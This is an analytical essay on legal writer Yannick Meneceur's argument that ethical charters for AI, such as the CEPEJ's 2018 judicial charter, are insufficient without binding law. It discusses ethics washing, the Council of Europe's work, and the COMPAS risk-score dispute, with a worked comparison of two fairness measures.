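# Yannick Meneceur's case against ethics-only AI governance and for binding law

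## From an ethical charter to binding law: Meneceur's texts since 2018

Yannick Meneceur is a French magistrate and legal writer who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), especially its use in the courts. He argues that ethical principles and voluntary charters cannot protect people on their own, and that states need enforceable rules based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For several years he advised the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. During those years, governments, companies and international bodies published many sets of ethical principles for AI, and lawyers began to dispute whether such texts were a step towards regulation or a substitute for it. Meneceur's emphasis shifted during that dispute. In 2018 he was calling for a European ethical charter, but in May 2020 he published a book,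 *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* ("Artificial intelligence on trial"), whose subtitle is a plea for international and European regulation.

He came to the subject from both law and computing. In an interview with the software consultancy Avenue Code, he described his work as a prosecutor against cybercrime and counterfeiting, and then as an IT project manager in the French justice ministry. He remembered ministry staff resisting new software for the criminal courts, which was to replace older tools with a national database. He thought they had a point, because the old program fitted their work, while the new one was heavier and required more data entry to meet a need higher up the administration. Some people put the resistance down to a dislike of change.

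As a magistrate, he could be seconded to international organisations, and he joined the Council of Europe, where he advised first on technology in the courts and later on digital regulation more broadly. He became a head of division there, according to *Yannick Meneceur*, a profile on the French AI news site ActuIA. By November 2024 he was back in the French administration as an inspector of justice. He also teaches AI regulation part-time at the University of Strasbourg. A recent biography from the Ordre des avocats au Conseil d'État et à la Cour de cassation, the bar of France's two highest courts, describes him as a doctoral candidate in the same subject.

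### Soft law, binding law and the Council of Europe

Lawyers use the term soft law for principles, charters, recommendations and guidelines that no court or authority can enforce as law. Binding law consists of treaties, regulations and statutes, which create legal duties for those they cover. Self-regulation means rules that companies write and apply to themselves. The difference between soft and binding law matters most when somebody breaks a rule. A person harmed by a company's breach of a statute may be able to sue or complain to a regulator. If the company has only departed from a charter, the person can object publicly but cannot enforce the charter. Treaties bind the states that ratify them and mostly reach companies through national legislation.

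The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and has no economic mandate. It had 47 member states when Meneceur worked there, including Russia and Turkey. It produces both binding and non-binding texts. The European Convention on Human Rights is a binding treaty, and individuals can take a state to the court in Strasbourg for violating it. The Council's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ, from its French initials) compares the member states' judicial systems and issues guidelines, which are soft law. Meneceur's secondment began with work on technology in the courts, and in 2018 he signed his articles as a magistrate on secondment to the CEPEJ.

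### An ethics "en urgence"

The immediate issue in 2018 was predictive justice, software that uses past data to estimate the outcome of a case or a person's risk of offending. Meneceur (2018), in *Le numérique, levier essentiel d'une meilleure efficacité et qualité de la justice*, reported that judges in the member states did not seem to use such software in their daily work, although local trials had taken place and public decision-makers were increasingly attracted to it. He ended by announcing that the CEPEJ would adopt an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems before the end of the year.

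A month later, in October 2018, Meneceur argued at length for a shared ethics in *Les systèmes judiciaires européens à l'épreuve du développement de l'intelligence artificielle*. He called for it "en urgence" (as a matter of urgency) and sketched six principles for machine learning applied to court decisions. He thought a general ethics of AI would give too little weight to the problems particular to each field, so he combined general rules with rules for the courts. He called the list exploratory. His sources included the Montreal and Toronto declarations on AI, the work of the French data protection authority and Google's principles.

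Three of the six concern the rights of individuals:

- **Discrimination.** Machine learning can reproduce the biases of the society that supplies its data. Designers should try to neutralise them from the outset and document in plain language how they did so, or else warn the user.
- **Fair trial and effective remedy.** A judge remains responsible for the decision and cannot justify it solely by a system's output. Lawyers remain free to choose their strategy, and no legal professional becomes liable merely for departing from what the software proposed. Tools that people use before a case reaches court should not restrict access to an independent tribunal.
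- **Profiling.** Nobody should use court data to build profiles of judges, parties or witnesses that compromise their private lives, put pressure on them or endanger their dignity or safety.

The remaining three concern the way developers build a system:

- **Impact assessment.** Developers should hold workshops with legal professionals and social scientists to assess effects on fundamental rights, and should keep revising the assessment as experience comes in.
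- **Data quality and security.** Court decisions that serve as training data should come from certified sources and stay unaltered until the learning mechanism uses them, with a trace of the whole process.
- **Transparency, neutrality and fairness.** Certified outside bodies should audit systems regularly. Where full technical transparency is impossible, developers should still explain the underlying logic in ordinary language, and a party should be able to challenge it before a judge. Meneceur also wanted free access to the training data and published error rates.

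For supervision he suggested national or European institutions, perhaps ad hoc ethics committees or "commissariats aux algorithmes" (offices for algorithms).

"Ethics" is a slightly misleading word for much of this, because Meneceur tied each of the three principles on individual rights to articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that already bound every member state: Article 14 for discrimination, Articles 6 and 13 for trial and remedy, and Article 8 for private life. His list applied these articles to private designers of legal software, whom the Convention does not bind directly, but included no sanction for violations.

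Meneceur himself raised the obvious objection that soft law has no binding force, and that its spread can be read as a sign that the state is failing as a guarantor of rights. On this view, only conventions, constitutions and statutes would be effective. He did not reject the objection, and wrote that such law would probably come. In a footnote he mentioned the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, as a model that people were already citing. But he argued that less binding forms could meanwhile serve as "laboratories" for separating the essential from the incidental. They could also feed public debate and help legislators avoid the haste that leaves statutes on digital matters with only a subsidiary role. He set no date for the law and no test for deciding when soft law had done this preparatory work. This is a gap in the argument, because a government or company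 that wanted to delay legislation could use the same reasoning indefinitely.

He titled his other 2018 text on the subject, a chapter in a Dalloz volume on civil procedure, "towards an indispensable European ethical charter of artificial intelligence", which leaves little doubt that such a charter was his priority at the time.

### The CEPEJ Charter and his part in it

The CEPEJ adopted its *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* at a plenary meeting on 3 and 4 December 2018. The charter contains five principles: respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and "under user control". The last covers the freedom of legal professionals to depart from a system's result and the right of a party to have a court hear the case directly. The commission addressed the charter to the public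 and private bodies that design and deploy AI tools for judicial systems, and to legislators.

The charter's compliance procedure shows how soft law works in practice. The commission considered it "desirable" that those bodies regularly review their own application of the principles, give reasons where they fall short and draw up a plan to improve. Independent authorities "could" periodically assess how far everyone endorsed the principles. The commission also supplied a checklist. In a summary for practitioners, the French lawyer Bensoussan (2019) wrote that designers place themselves on a scale for each principle, from full integration on the left to none on the right. The charter sets no penalty for a designer who ticks the right-hand box.

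The published record shows only part of Meneceur's role in the charter and does not establish that he wrote it. He worked for the CEPEJ on secondment in the months before the adoption, announced the charter in print and later presented it to lawyers. His October article also overlaps closely with the charter. Both require, in almost the same words, that training data come from certified sources and stay unaltered until the machine uses them, and both recommend "human rights by design", meaning that developers build the protection of rights into a system from the start. Yet the in-depth study attached to the charter does not credit him. Xavier Ronsin, first president of the Rennes court of appeal, and Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, prepared it with contributions from six other experts. The overlap may mean that Meneceur helped to write the charter, or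 that he drew on a draft already circulating in the office.

### From the charter to a plea for regulation

In March 2019, less than four months after the adoption, Meneceur published an article in the law journal *La Semaine Juridique* on the "lessons" of Europe's various ethics of AI. He was now taking stock of existing ethical texts, after asking for one a few months earlier. In the Université de Strasbourg's list of his publications, "ethics" recurs in his French titles up to 2019, and "regulation" replaces it from 2020.

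In June 2019, only six months after the CEPEJ adopted its charter, Meneceur was presenting a treaty as a possible next stage. His slides for a conference of the French national bar council, *Les enjeux numériques vu du Conseil de l'Europe* (Meneceur, 2019), set out the charter's five principles and then list directions for further work. The list includes legal liability, a possible precautionary principle for algorithms and, as the last item, the question "Vers une Convention-cadre ?" ("Towards a framework convention?"). A framework convention is a treaty that lays down general obligations and leaves much of the detail to the states that join.

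In his interview with Avenue Code, shortly before the book came out, Meneceur said that operators must respect not "a simple ethic" but "a binding and imperative legal framework". He was talking about online justice, and the framework he meant was the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees access to a judge and a fair trial. He was pointing out that private companies offering to settle disputes are entering a field where binding rules already exist. He was not asking for a new AI law here, though readers could easily take the remark for the turning point. The same idea underlay the rights principles of 2018, but he put it more sharply in the interview.

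Meneceur first openly called for new law in his book of May 2020, which won the prize of the Cercle Montesquieu, an association of in-house lawyers, in 2021. In the title of a May 2021 article in the journal *Dalloz IP/IT*, he states that trust in AI in the justice system "will come from international regulation". He continued to argue for regulation in an article on the legal frameworks of intergovernmental organisations and in a chapter of *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). The chapter begins with the Council of Europe's experience of regulating technology.

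### Where he stands now

Meneceur's recent work deals more with how AI is used than with treaties. In his November 2024 book on generative AI and the legal professions, he proposes a principle of "minimisation and proportionality" in the use of AI systems (the passage is reproduced in a LexisNexis white paper). His reasons are bias, energy consumption and the temptation to treat every problem as a technical one. He argues that an organisation should first ask why it wants such a system, and only then look for tasks where it would add real value. He had already said in the 2020 interview that people must learn to give up digital tools that do not meet a need. His 2025 article in *Les Cahiers de la Justice*, which Cairn.info's *Yannick Meneceur* lists as his latest publication, is subtitled "Ambitions of an approximation industry", so he evidently still has doubts about the technology itself.

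The fullest recent account of his view of regulation is a talk he gave in Paris in March 2025, reported in *Les 4 grands défis des professionnels du droit* (2025), a press review by the legal publisher Lamy Liaisons. He started from the Collingridge dilemma, described in 1980: while a technology is young, regulators know too little about it to control it well, and once it has spread, control comes too late. In response, he proposes combining rules set beforehand, including both ethics and legal compliance, with liability and sanctions afterwards. He also wants technical measures such as logging and documentation, and human ones such as supervision and regular training. He spoke with some irony of an "effervescence of good intentions", in which norms, standards, charters and codes of practice accumulate and conflict. He added that users, meaning the people who work with the tools rather than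 the companies that sell them, should also adopt good habits and in a sense regulate themselves.

Meneceur's 2025 scheme includes ethics, which he had probably never abandoned. In 2021 he expected trust to come from international regulation, but in 2025 he treats regulation as one part of a wider arrangement. That arrangement includes sanctions, which no charter can supply.

Meneceur's position in October 2018 suggests that his later call for binding law was mostly not a reversal. He already expected binding law, named a treaty that could serve as a model, and defended soft law as preparation for it. He also held that the law and the courts should decide what counts as a fair risk score, and he distrusted self-regulation by technology companies. But predicting a law is a weaker position than campaigning for one, so what he was asking for does seem to have changed. In 2018 he treated the charter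 as urgent and legislation as likely to follow, and by 2020 he treated legislation as urgent.

The sequence has also been less tidy than the image of a laboratory implies, because soft law now accompanies binding law as well as preceding it, at least in the courts. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and the European Union adopted its AI Act. In December 2025 the CEPEJ adopted further non-binding guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux*.

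### Writing in his own name

In a footnote to the October 2018 article, Meneceur states that it is a personal analysis and does not commit the Council of Europe. The disclaimer protects the organisation but does not show how far his job shaped his views. He called for a charter while the CEPEJ was preparing one, and for international regulation while the Council of Europe's ad hoc committee on AI, CAHAI, was studying a legal framework. ActuIA reported that he and Clementina Barbaro, the committee's co-secretary, were the two guests at a June 2020 discussion in a Strasbourg bookshop on how to regulate AI.

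Meneceur's work at the Council of Europe affects how much weight his testimony should carry, but not the soundness of his reasoning, which anyone can check. Drafting treaties is a large part of what the Council does, so an adviser there who recommends a treaty offers less independent support for the idea than an outsider would. But he also had first-hand knowledge of how the institution works, which few outside critics share. He was still asking for liability and sanctions in March 2025, after he had left, which suggests that the view was his own.

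## Why Meneceur finds ethical principles insufficient

Meneceur already had doubts about ethics without law in his October 2018 article calling for a charter. He noted that Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were voluntarily promoting "ethics by design", and asked which ethics they meant. Any claim to self-regulation, he wrote, immediately raises questions of legitimacy, relevance and effectiveness. He made this point in a single sentence, so the detail has to come from the rest of the article and from other lawyers who have worked on the same problem.

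### Legitimacy, relevance and effectiveness

Software that scores people contains value judgements, such as which kind of error is worse, and Meneceur did not think private designers had the legitimacy to settle them. His example was COMPAS, an American tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. He added that only a very small number of experts can debate the science behind such tools, so most of the people affected cannot challenge it. He feared a move from democratic representation and the rule of law towards a society confined within equations designed by computer scientists. He also cited e-Court, a private online arbitration service in the Netherlands that caused controversy because it complicated access to the courts and lacked transparency.

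This objection is strong against companies but much weaker against other bodies that write soft law. The CEPEJ works through representatives of the member states' justice ministries, so its charter is about as legitimate as a non-binding text can be. Legislation also has problems with legitimacy. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation around the world, warns that uneven access to key information increases the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules meant to restrain them.

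Relevance is about whether the rules fit the use. Meneceur complained that some technology entrepreneurs expect machine learning to solve every problem, and ignore methodological caution and the most obvious findings of social science. They treat the output of their tools as a norm to follow, when it is only an imperfect and slanted picture of reality. People who misunderstand a field like this are unlikely to write good rules for it. For instance, the designer of a tool that predicts divorce payments cannot tell from a principle of "fairness" whether the couple's address may affect the amount. But a company could fix this by consulting judges and social scientists, as Meneceur recommended. A legislator in a hurry can also misunderstand the courts just as badly. Relevance is therefore an argument for well-informed rules, whether or not they are binding.

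Soft law is weakest in its effectiveness, meaning what happens after a breach. In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) found that none of the recent AI declarations they examined, including texts from the G7 and the Council of Europe, set up institutions or clearly assigned responsibility. An ethics board is also a poor check on a company that can abolish it at will. Delacroix and Wagner recall that Google created an AI ethics board and dissolved it little more than a week later, after its staff and the public had criticised the board's composition and remit.

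The Google episode also counts slightly in favour of voluntary arrangements, because employees and outsiders got a result without any law. But such pressure depends on publicity, which a person rejected by an automated hiring system will not usually get.

The best reason to expect self-regulation to fail is that the people who develop and sell a technology do not always have the same interests as the people it may harm. Companies may then use self-regulation to get round mandatory rules. The Council of Europe's ad hoc committee on AI made this argument in its December 2020 feasibility study, which the Belgian law professor Yves Poullet quotes in a conference paper (Poullet (2021), in *About some international documents relating to the ethics of artificial intelligence*). The committee concluded that soft law "cannot substitute mandatory governance", but can complement it where interests are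 better aligned and there is no substantive risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The study's test gives Meneceur's argument a way to tell where a charter might be enough, which it lacked in 2018. A voluntary standard for sorting a law firm's old files could pass, but one for software that influences a prison sentence could not. The study came from his own employer, but its reasoning is more precise than his one sentence on self-regulation.

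### The objection to a general ethics

Meneceur complained that a general ethics of AI neglects the problems of each field, and relied on Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft's research laboratory, for support. At a conference in Brussels in June 2018, Horvitz had said it was difficult to write general rules for so wide a field, and pointed out that engineering, for example, has no general ethics.

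Horvitz's remark is doubtful if taken literally, because professional engineering societies do have general codes of ethics, which typically put public safety first. But an engineer building a bridge also needs technical standards, and someone has to inspect the result. The comparison supports the more modest claim that general principles leave out most of what is needed.

Delacroix and Wagner describe a worse kind of dilution. In December 2018 the European Commission's expert group on AI published draft ethics guidelines that treated fundamental rights as the "bedrock" of ethical principles. The group then arrived at five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. Delacroix and Wagner object that translating human dignity and freedom of expression into "do good" removes much of their legal meaning. A journalist can go to court over a violation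 of free expression, whereas nobody can sue because a system has failed to do good. The ethical text therefore falls short of law and can also obscure rights that people already have. Meneceur's 2018 principles mostly avoided the problem by referring to the European Convention on Human Rights.

Even so, the objection is to generality, and it applies as much to a vague statute as to a vague charter. Meneceur's answer in 2018 was a more specific ethics. In *L'éthique située de l'IA et ses controverses*, Zacklad and Rouvroy respond to a similar complaint by proposing a "situated ethics" as an alternative to what they call "incantatory" talk of ethical AI. They want better ethics, and Horvitz's remark, taken alone, also supports that. The objection is also a difficulty for Meneceur's later plea for international regulation, since a treaty on AI has to cover many fields at once.

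### More than fifty charters

By 2020 Meneceur had collected many ethical frameworks for AI. Poullet (2021), in a later version of his paper published as a book chapter, reports that the appendix to Meneceur's *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* lists more than fifty "ethical or non-binding frameworks" for AI and data science (pages 409 to 417), and that a "very critical" analysis of the movement in favour of such frameworks begins on page 199. Poullet mentions this in a footnote and does not summarise the analysis, so his account is good evidence of the size of the collection and of Meneceur's attitude to it, but not of the book's argument.

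Other totals differ widely. According to the Council of Europe's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee*, a speech from late 2019, there were four or five ethical charters on AI worldwide in 2006 and nearly two hundred by the time of the meeting. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, analysed 41 documents without aiming for completeness. He built on an existing collection that excluded texts calling for principles without proposing any. "More than fifty" is therefore the length of Meneceur's list, and the number of charters worldwide depends on what counts as a charter.

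Lists like these show that ethical guidelines have multiplied, and comparing the documents can show that they overlap. In *Lignes directrices sur l'éthique en matière d'IA*, a report for the same committee, Ienca and Vayena (2020) found clear agreement that AI should be "ethical" but continuing dispute about what that means and requires. This supports Meneceur's argument, because a company that can choose among dozens of texts may pick the least demanding one.

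Counting the charters cannot show why people wrote them or whether any developer behaved differently afterwards. To find out whether behaviour changed, somebody would have to compare a company's conduct before and after it adopted its principles. An optimist could read the list as a sign that governments, companies and universities were converging on something that legislators could later use.

The totals also mix very different documents. The Council of Europe speech called the charters "instruments of self-regulation", although it also said that governments had issued some of them. Rochel sorted his documents into four groups:

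- soft law from states and international organisations
- process-oriented soft law
- expertise-oriented soft law
- standards that matter in practice, whatever their formal status

He concluded that how much of this counts as law depends on one's theory of international law. The grouping matters for Meneceur's purposes because different parties chose the rules in a United Nations text and in a company's list of values.

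### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language or bodies to look responsible while avoiding, delaying or weakening legal rules. The term was in use by 2016, when a report by the consultancy Castlebridge referred to a "new paradigm of ethics washing". In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge against the European Commission's guidelines, although he had sat on the expert group that wrote them. Delacroix and Wagner, who cite both, argue that the real purpose of corporate ethics boards and guidelines is political, and that they succeed if they prevent legal regulation or reduce its scope. In an earlier chapter, which Poullet quotes, Wagner wrote that ethics had become "the new industry self-regulation".

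Meneceur's October 2018 article does not use the expression, though readers could easily attribute the same accusation to him. In the article he expressly declined to discuss the industry's deeper motives, but he did write that the ethical talk of some technology entrepreneurs differs in many respects from their actions. This is thin evidence, because he described a general habit of mind and did not name a company that had broken a stated principle. A gap between words and conduct could also have several causes, such as cynicism in the company or engineers who never read what its policy department published.

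Bad faith and weakness are separate charges that need different evidence. Proving bad faith requires something like internal documents or lobbying records, because companies' public statements do not settle the matter. Delacroix and Wagner note that even Facebook and Microsoft have called for more regulation. The companies may have meant it, or they may have hoped to influence rules that were coming anyway.

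It is much easier to show that ethical principles are weak than that companies adopt them insincerely. Even a sincere company can drop a principle when a competitor ignores it, and the people it harms have nothing to enforce. Meneceur's case for binding law depends only on the principles being weak, so he lost little by leaving motives aside.

Ethical debate can also draw attention away from regulation without anybody planning it. Delacroix and Wagner give the example of self-driving cars, where the public has spent a lot of time on versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. They think the better question was why the authorities let Uber put poorly developed systems on public roads. Laws can mislead people too, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that blurred definitions of "AI regulation" create a false sense of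 safety.

### What ethics can add

Some critics of ethics washing have gone too far and dismissed ethics itself. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar whom Delacroix and Wagner cite, warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) against dismissing moral philosophy just because companies have misused its vocabulary. Delacroix and Wagner share her concern and call ethics the "critical best friend" of legal regulation, because somebody has to keep asking whether the law itself is right. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault (2022), in *Droit et soft ethics dans l'encadrement normatif de l'IA*, also treat law and ethics as distinct efforts with a common aim, and try to work out where each belongs.

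Poullet accepts much of Meneceur's worry. He writes that ethics could serve as an "alibi" for rejecting new binding rules, and thinks the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI can be read that way. But he also finds that the ethical texts cover collective matters such as social justice, democracy and the environment, as well as individual rights. This is a contribution because a court normally needs a claimant with a particular injury, and damage to democracy or the climate may not produce one. Poullet also reports the view in UNESCO's draft recommendation that ethical guidelines usefully complement law, which adapts slowly to new technology.

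These replies count against a version of the argument that Meneceur does not seem to hold, since his 2025 scheme still included ethics. Delacroix and Wagner's own model is British healthcare, where professional ethics and regulation have developed together. A tribunal with statutory powers may strike off a doctor who ignores professional standards. Ethics there has an enforcement system behind it, which is close to what Meneceur wants.

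A more serious reply is that soft law sometimes develops into binding law, as in Poullet's account of the European Union. The expert group's guidelines of April 2019 contributed to the Commission's White Paper of February 2020. In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution with a draft regulation attached, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed its own regulation. This roughly matches Meneceur's 2018 defence of soft law as preparation for legislation. One speaker recorded by openparliament.ca took a similar view of the Montreal Declaration, one of Meneceur's sources in 2018. The speaker called it a kind of voluntary code and a step in the right direction, but thought it was time to impose binding rules or even ban some systems.

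Ethical principles alone are still insufficient, since they gained force when legislators acted. The European Parliament took that view in its resolution, stating that common ethical principles "are only effective when they are also enshrined in law" and that someone identifiable must be responsible for monitoring compliance.

When ethical principles become law, the question of who chose them may return. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, sums up the process in a subtitle, "Fuzzy Ethics Diffuse into Domestic Law and Sideline International Law". Conventionally, states agree on a treaty and then apply it at home. If ethical norms enter national law by another route, the people who drafted the ethics charters gain influence over the law without having been elected. Meneceur should find this more troubling than a charter that everyone ignores.

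### Two voluntary texts of 2026

Governments and companies have continued to write voluntary texts. In February 2026, dozens of governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the AI Impact Summit in India. The objection to companies writing their own rules does not apply here, because these governments can claim a public mandate, at least to the extent that each has one at home. However, the declaration is not a treaty, and each government judges its own conduct under it. A government that ignores it may face criticism from the others, but a citizen cannot rely on it in court.

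Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 is self-regulation in the strict sense, because the company wrote it for its own models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (*THE Journal*, September 2026), the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements are far more specific than "do no harm", and an outsider with access to the model could test some of them. But the code is also general, covering models that people may use in almost any field, and it comes from the company whose research director once stressed how hard such rules are to write.

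Microsoft decides what the final code will contain and how to apply it. It had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no record of compliance to examine. If a model broke the rules, the company could retrain it or amend the code, and a harmed user would have to seek a remedy in ordinary law.

Ordinary law may sometimes make an ethical code enforceable. Under the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader that advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks it can be found to have misled consumers. But the commitment it breaks must be firm and verifiable, and most ethical charters would not meet that condition. Some commitments in a final Microsoft code might, if the company presented the code to customers as binding.

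## Evidence from the courts: risk scores and predicted judgments

Meneceur takes most of his examples from the justice system, partly because he is a magistrate. Courts are also a good place to test his argument. In his October 2018 article, he wrote that putting these technologies in their proper place was most urgent where a decision could restrict somebody's freedom. A court can send a person to prison, but it has to hear both sides, give reasons and usually allow an appeal. These are old and detailed standards for a good decision, and few employers or banks work under anything comparable.

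### The COMPAS figures

His main example is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool from the American company Northpointe, now called equivant. Judges in several states have used it when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial or what sentence to pass. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, made it notorious in 2016 with its investigation *Machine Bias*. Defendants answer the tool's 137 questions, or officials fill in the answers from criminal records. None of the questions is about ethnicity. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe told the journalists that education and employment were factors, but kept the calculation secret.

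Meneceur reports that ProPublica checked COMPAS's predictions of reoffending for almost 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and found that only 61% were correct. It also found that the tool overstated the risk for Black defendants, and that White defendants who reoffended were twice as likely as Black reoffenders to have had a low score. Meneceur concluded that COMPAS had given judges discriminatory indicators even though it did not use ethnicity.

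The original figures mostly support Meneceur, but he misreads the 61%. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, it is the share of people with medium or high scores who went on to reoffend. The same document says loosely that the score "correctly predicted" reoffending 61% of the time, which may have misled him. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* describes the figure correctly. Counting all predictions, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 people, or 65%. That is still poor, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time.

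The error rates are also based on those 7,214 people, whom ProPublica could follow for two years, not on the full 10,000. The percentages below come from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

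Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. This inflates the reoffending rate and the 61% figure. The error does not affect the contrast between 45% and 23%, because those two figures count only people who did not reoffend.

Meneceur's explanation of the disparity is less secure. He suggested that other data, such as place of residence, had indirectly brought ethnicity into the scores. ProPublica could not have shown this, because its journalists saw the scores but not the formula. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which tries to reconstruct part of the formula from public data, contradicts some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains. It also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated. The risk of such errors is a better argument for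 the outside audits Meneceur wanted than his guess about residence, since defendants can't check a calculation that is hidden from them.

### Two kinds of equality

*Response to ProPublica*, by COMPAS's maker equivant (formerly Northpointe), objects that the journalists' statistics ignored the two groups' different reoffending rates. The company preferred to ask whether flagged people in both groups reoffended at similar rates. COMPAS does reasonably well by that test, with rates of 63% and 59%. Meneceur cited Krishna Gummadi, a researcher at a Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken, who thought the two findings were compatible. Northpointe had looked at the people COMPAS flagged, and ProPublica at the people who did not reoffend.

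Gummadi's explanation, as Meneceur gives it, is that a tool set to catch more reoffenders will also flag more people wrongly. This is true, but it would happen even if everyone belonged to one group. The conflict between groups arises because their reoffending rates differ, and it follows from the definitions:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags. p is the group's reoffending rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of reoffenders the tool flags.

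Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in all, 120 of them wrongly, which is about 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend.

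The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable in both. Yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. The designer could lower the first group's rate of false flags to 17%, but to keep flags equally reliable, the tool would then catch only about 26% of that group's reoffenders instead of 60%. Better software would narrow the gap, but as long as the reoffending rates differ, the gap would close only if flags were never wrong.

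The reoffending rates are also questionable, because ProPublica counted new arrests, not new crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, p is distorted, and neither kind of equality corrects it.

A principle of "fairness" does not help a designer choose between definitions of fairness. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of AI policy documents, commissioned by the Council of Europe, in which justice and fairness were the notions that varied least from place to place, but it adds that they are "essentially contested concepts". ProPublica and Northpointe could both have endorsed the non-discrimination principle in the CEPEJ Charter and still disagreed about COMPAS. This is the strongest evidence in Meneceur's texts that general principles are insufficient, because the consequences of the vagueness can be calculated.

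### Who should choose

Meneceur argued that "certainly the law and the courts", rather than private designers, should decide what counts as fair, but he conceded that the American courts had not done so. Eric Loomis had challenged the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing, relying on his constitutional right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016 on the ground that the judge kept full discretion, although it required written warnings about the tool's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 26 June 2017. Binding law was therefore available, but it did not prevent the use of the score, and neither court said which error rates ought to be equal.

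A statute that only prohibits "unfair" scores could leave the choice as open as a charter that uses the same word. To settle the COMPAS dispute, parliament would have to specify, for instance, how far false positive rates may differ between groups, and accept that the tool will then miss more reoffenders. Law can also create a tool, as when the French government set up DataJust by decree. Rouvière (2020), in *L'intelligence artificielle*, discusses an article by Meneceur on DataJust, a justice ministry programme to inform people about compensation for physical injury.

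Meneceur is still right to prefer legislators and judges, but the reason is how they decide. Legislators argue in public and voters can replace them, and judges give reasons that a higher court can review. Northpointe made the same kind of choice inside a product whose formula it would not disclose. Legislators can also ban the scores, as *Abolish! Against the Use of Risk Assessment Algorithms* urges for sentencing, whereas a company that sells them is unlikely to decide that nobody should use them.

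France offers an example of a more specific law. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (Meneceur, 2025), a study Meneceur directed with master's students in Strasbourg, describes a 2016 blog post that used crude statistics to criticise individual judges over deportation cases. In 2019 Parliament made it an offence to profile judges and court clerks by analysing their decisions. This is far clearer than a principle about respecting privacy. Yet the study identifies a growing risk of profiling as the courts publish more decisions. In July 2025 an official working group proposed removing the names of all judges and clerks by default, which would make the offence harder to commit.

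### Why judging is not calculation

Besides COMPAS, which predicts what a defendant will do, Meneceur objects to software that predicts judges' decisions, and here he relies on an argument about law. His 2018 article explains the technique with an example about ice cream. A program given temperatures and sales figures can estimate how many ice creams a shop will sell at 25°C, but it cannot show whether customers came because of the heat or because the shop is very good. Similarly, a program for divorce payments uses the length of past marriages, the spouses' jobs, wealth, age and health, and the amounts courts awarded to suggest a range for a new couple. Meneceur warned that links between the words in a judgment and its outcome are even harder to interpret as causal than links between physical measurements.

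Even a correctly identified cause of a judgment would not be a legal reason for it. In his 2020 interview with Avenue Code, Meneceur called the idea of using AI to make court decisions "nonsense" and cited the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on the "open texture" of legal language. Hart argued that general words leave some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but somebody has to decide whether it covers a child's scooter. Meneceur thought these gaps let a party show what is new about a case and let the judge interpret the rule. He thought that applying a rule that leaves no such room is administration and no longer justice.

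That last step is weak because it makes the claim true by definition. Many people go to court over unpaid bills and fixed penalties, where the rule leaves little room for interpretation, and they still need a judge in case the alleged facts are wrong. Prediction can also be useful where the law is open-textured. A lawyer who tells a client that a claim will probably fail is predicting a judgment, and nobody objects. The argument works best against treating the prediction as a reason for the judgment, since "most courts awarded less" is no answer to a litigant who says that her case is different.

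The first French experiments gave Meneceur's argument some practical support. The Rennes court of appeal tried the prediction software Predictice in 2017 and was disappointed, and he wrote in 2025 that enthusiasm for such tools had since declined.

He connects all this to the Convention rights behind his 2018 principles. The 2025 study returns to e-Court, which did not properly tell users what they were agreeing to and looked confusingly like a public court. It also raises a newer concern about equality between the parties, because large law firms can afford specialised systems trained on their own files, while small ones use general tools that make things up more often.

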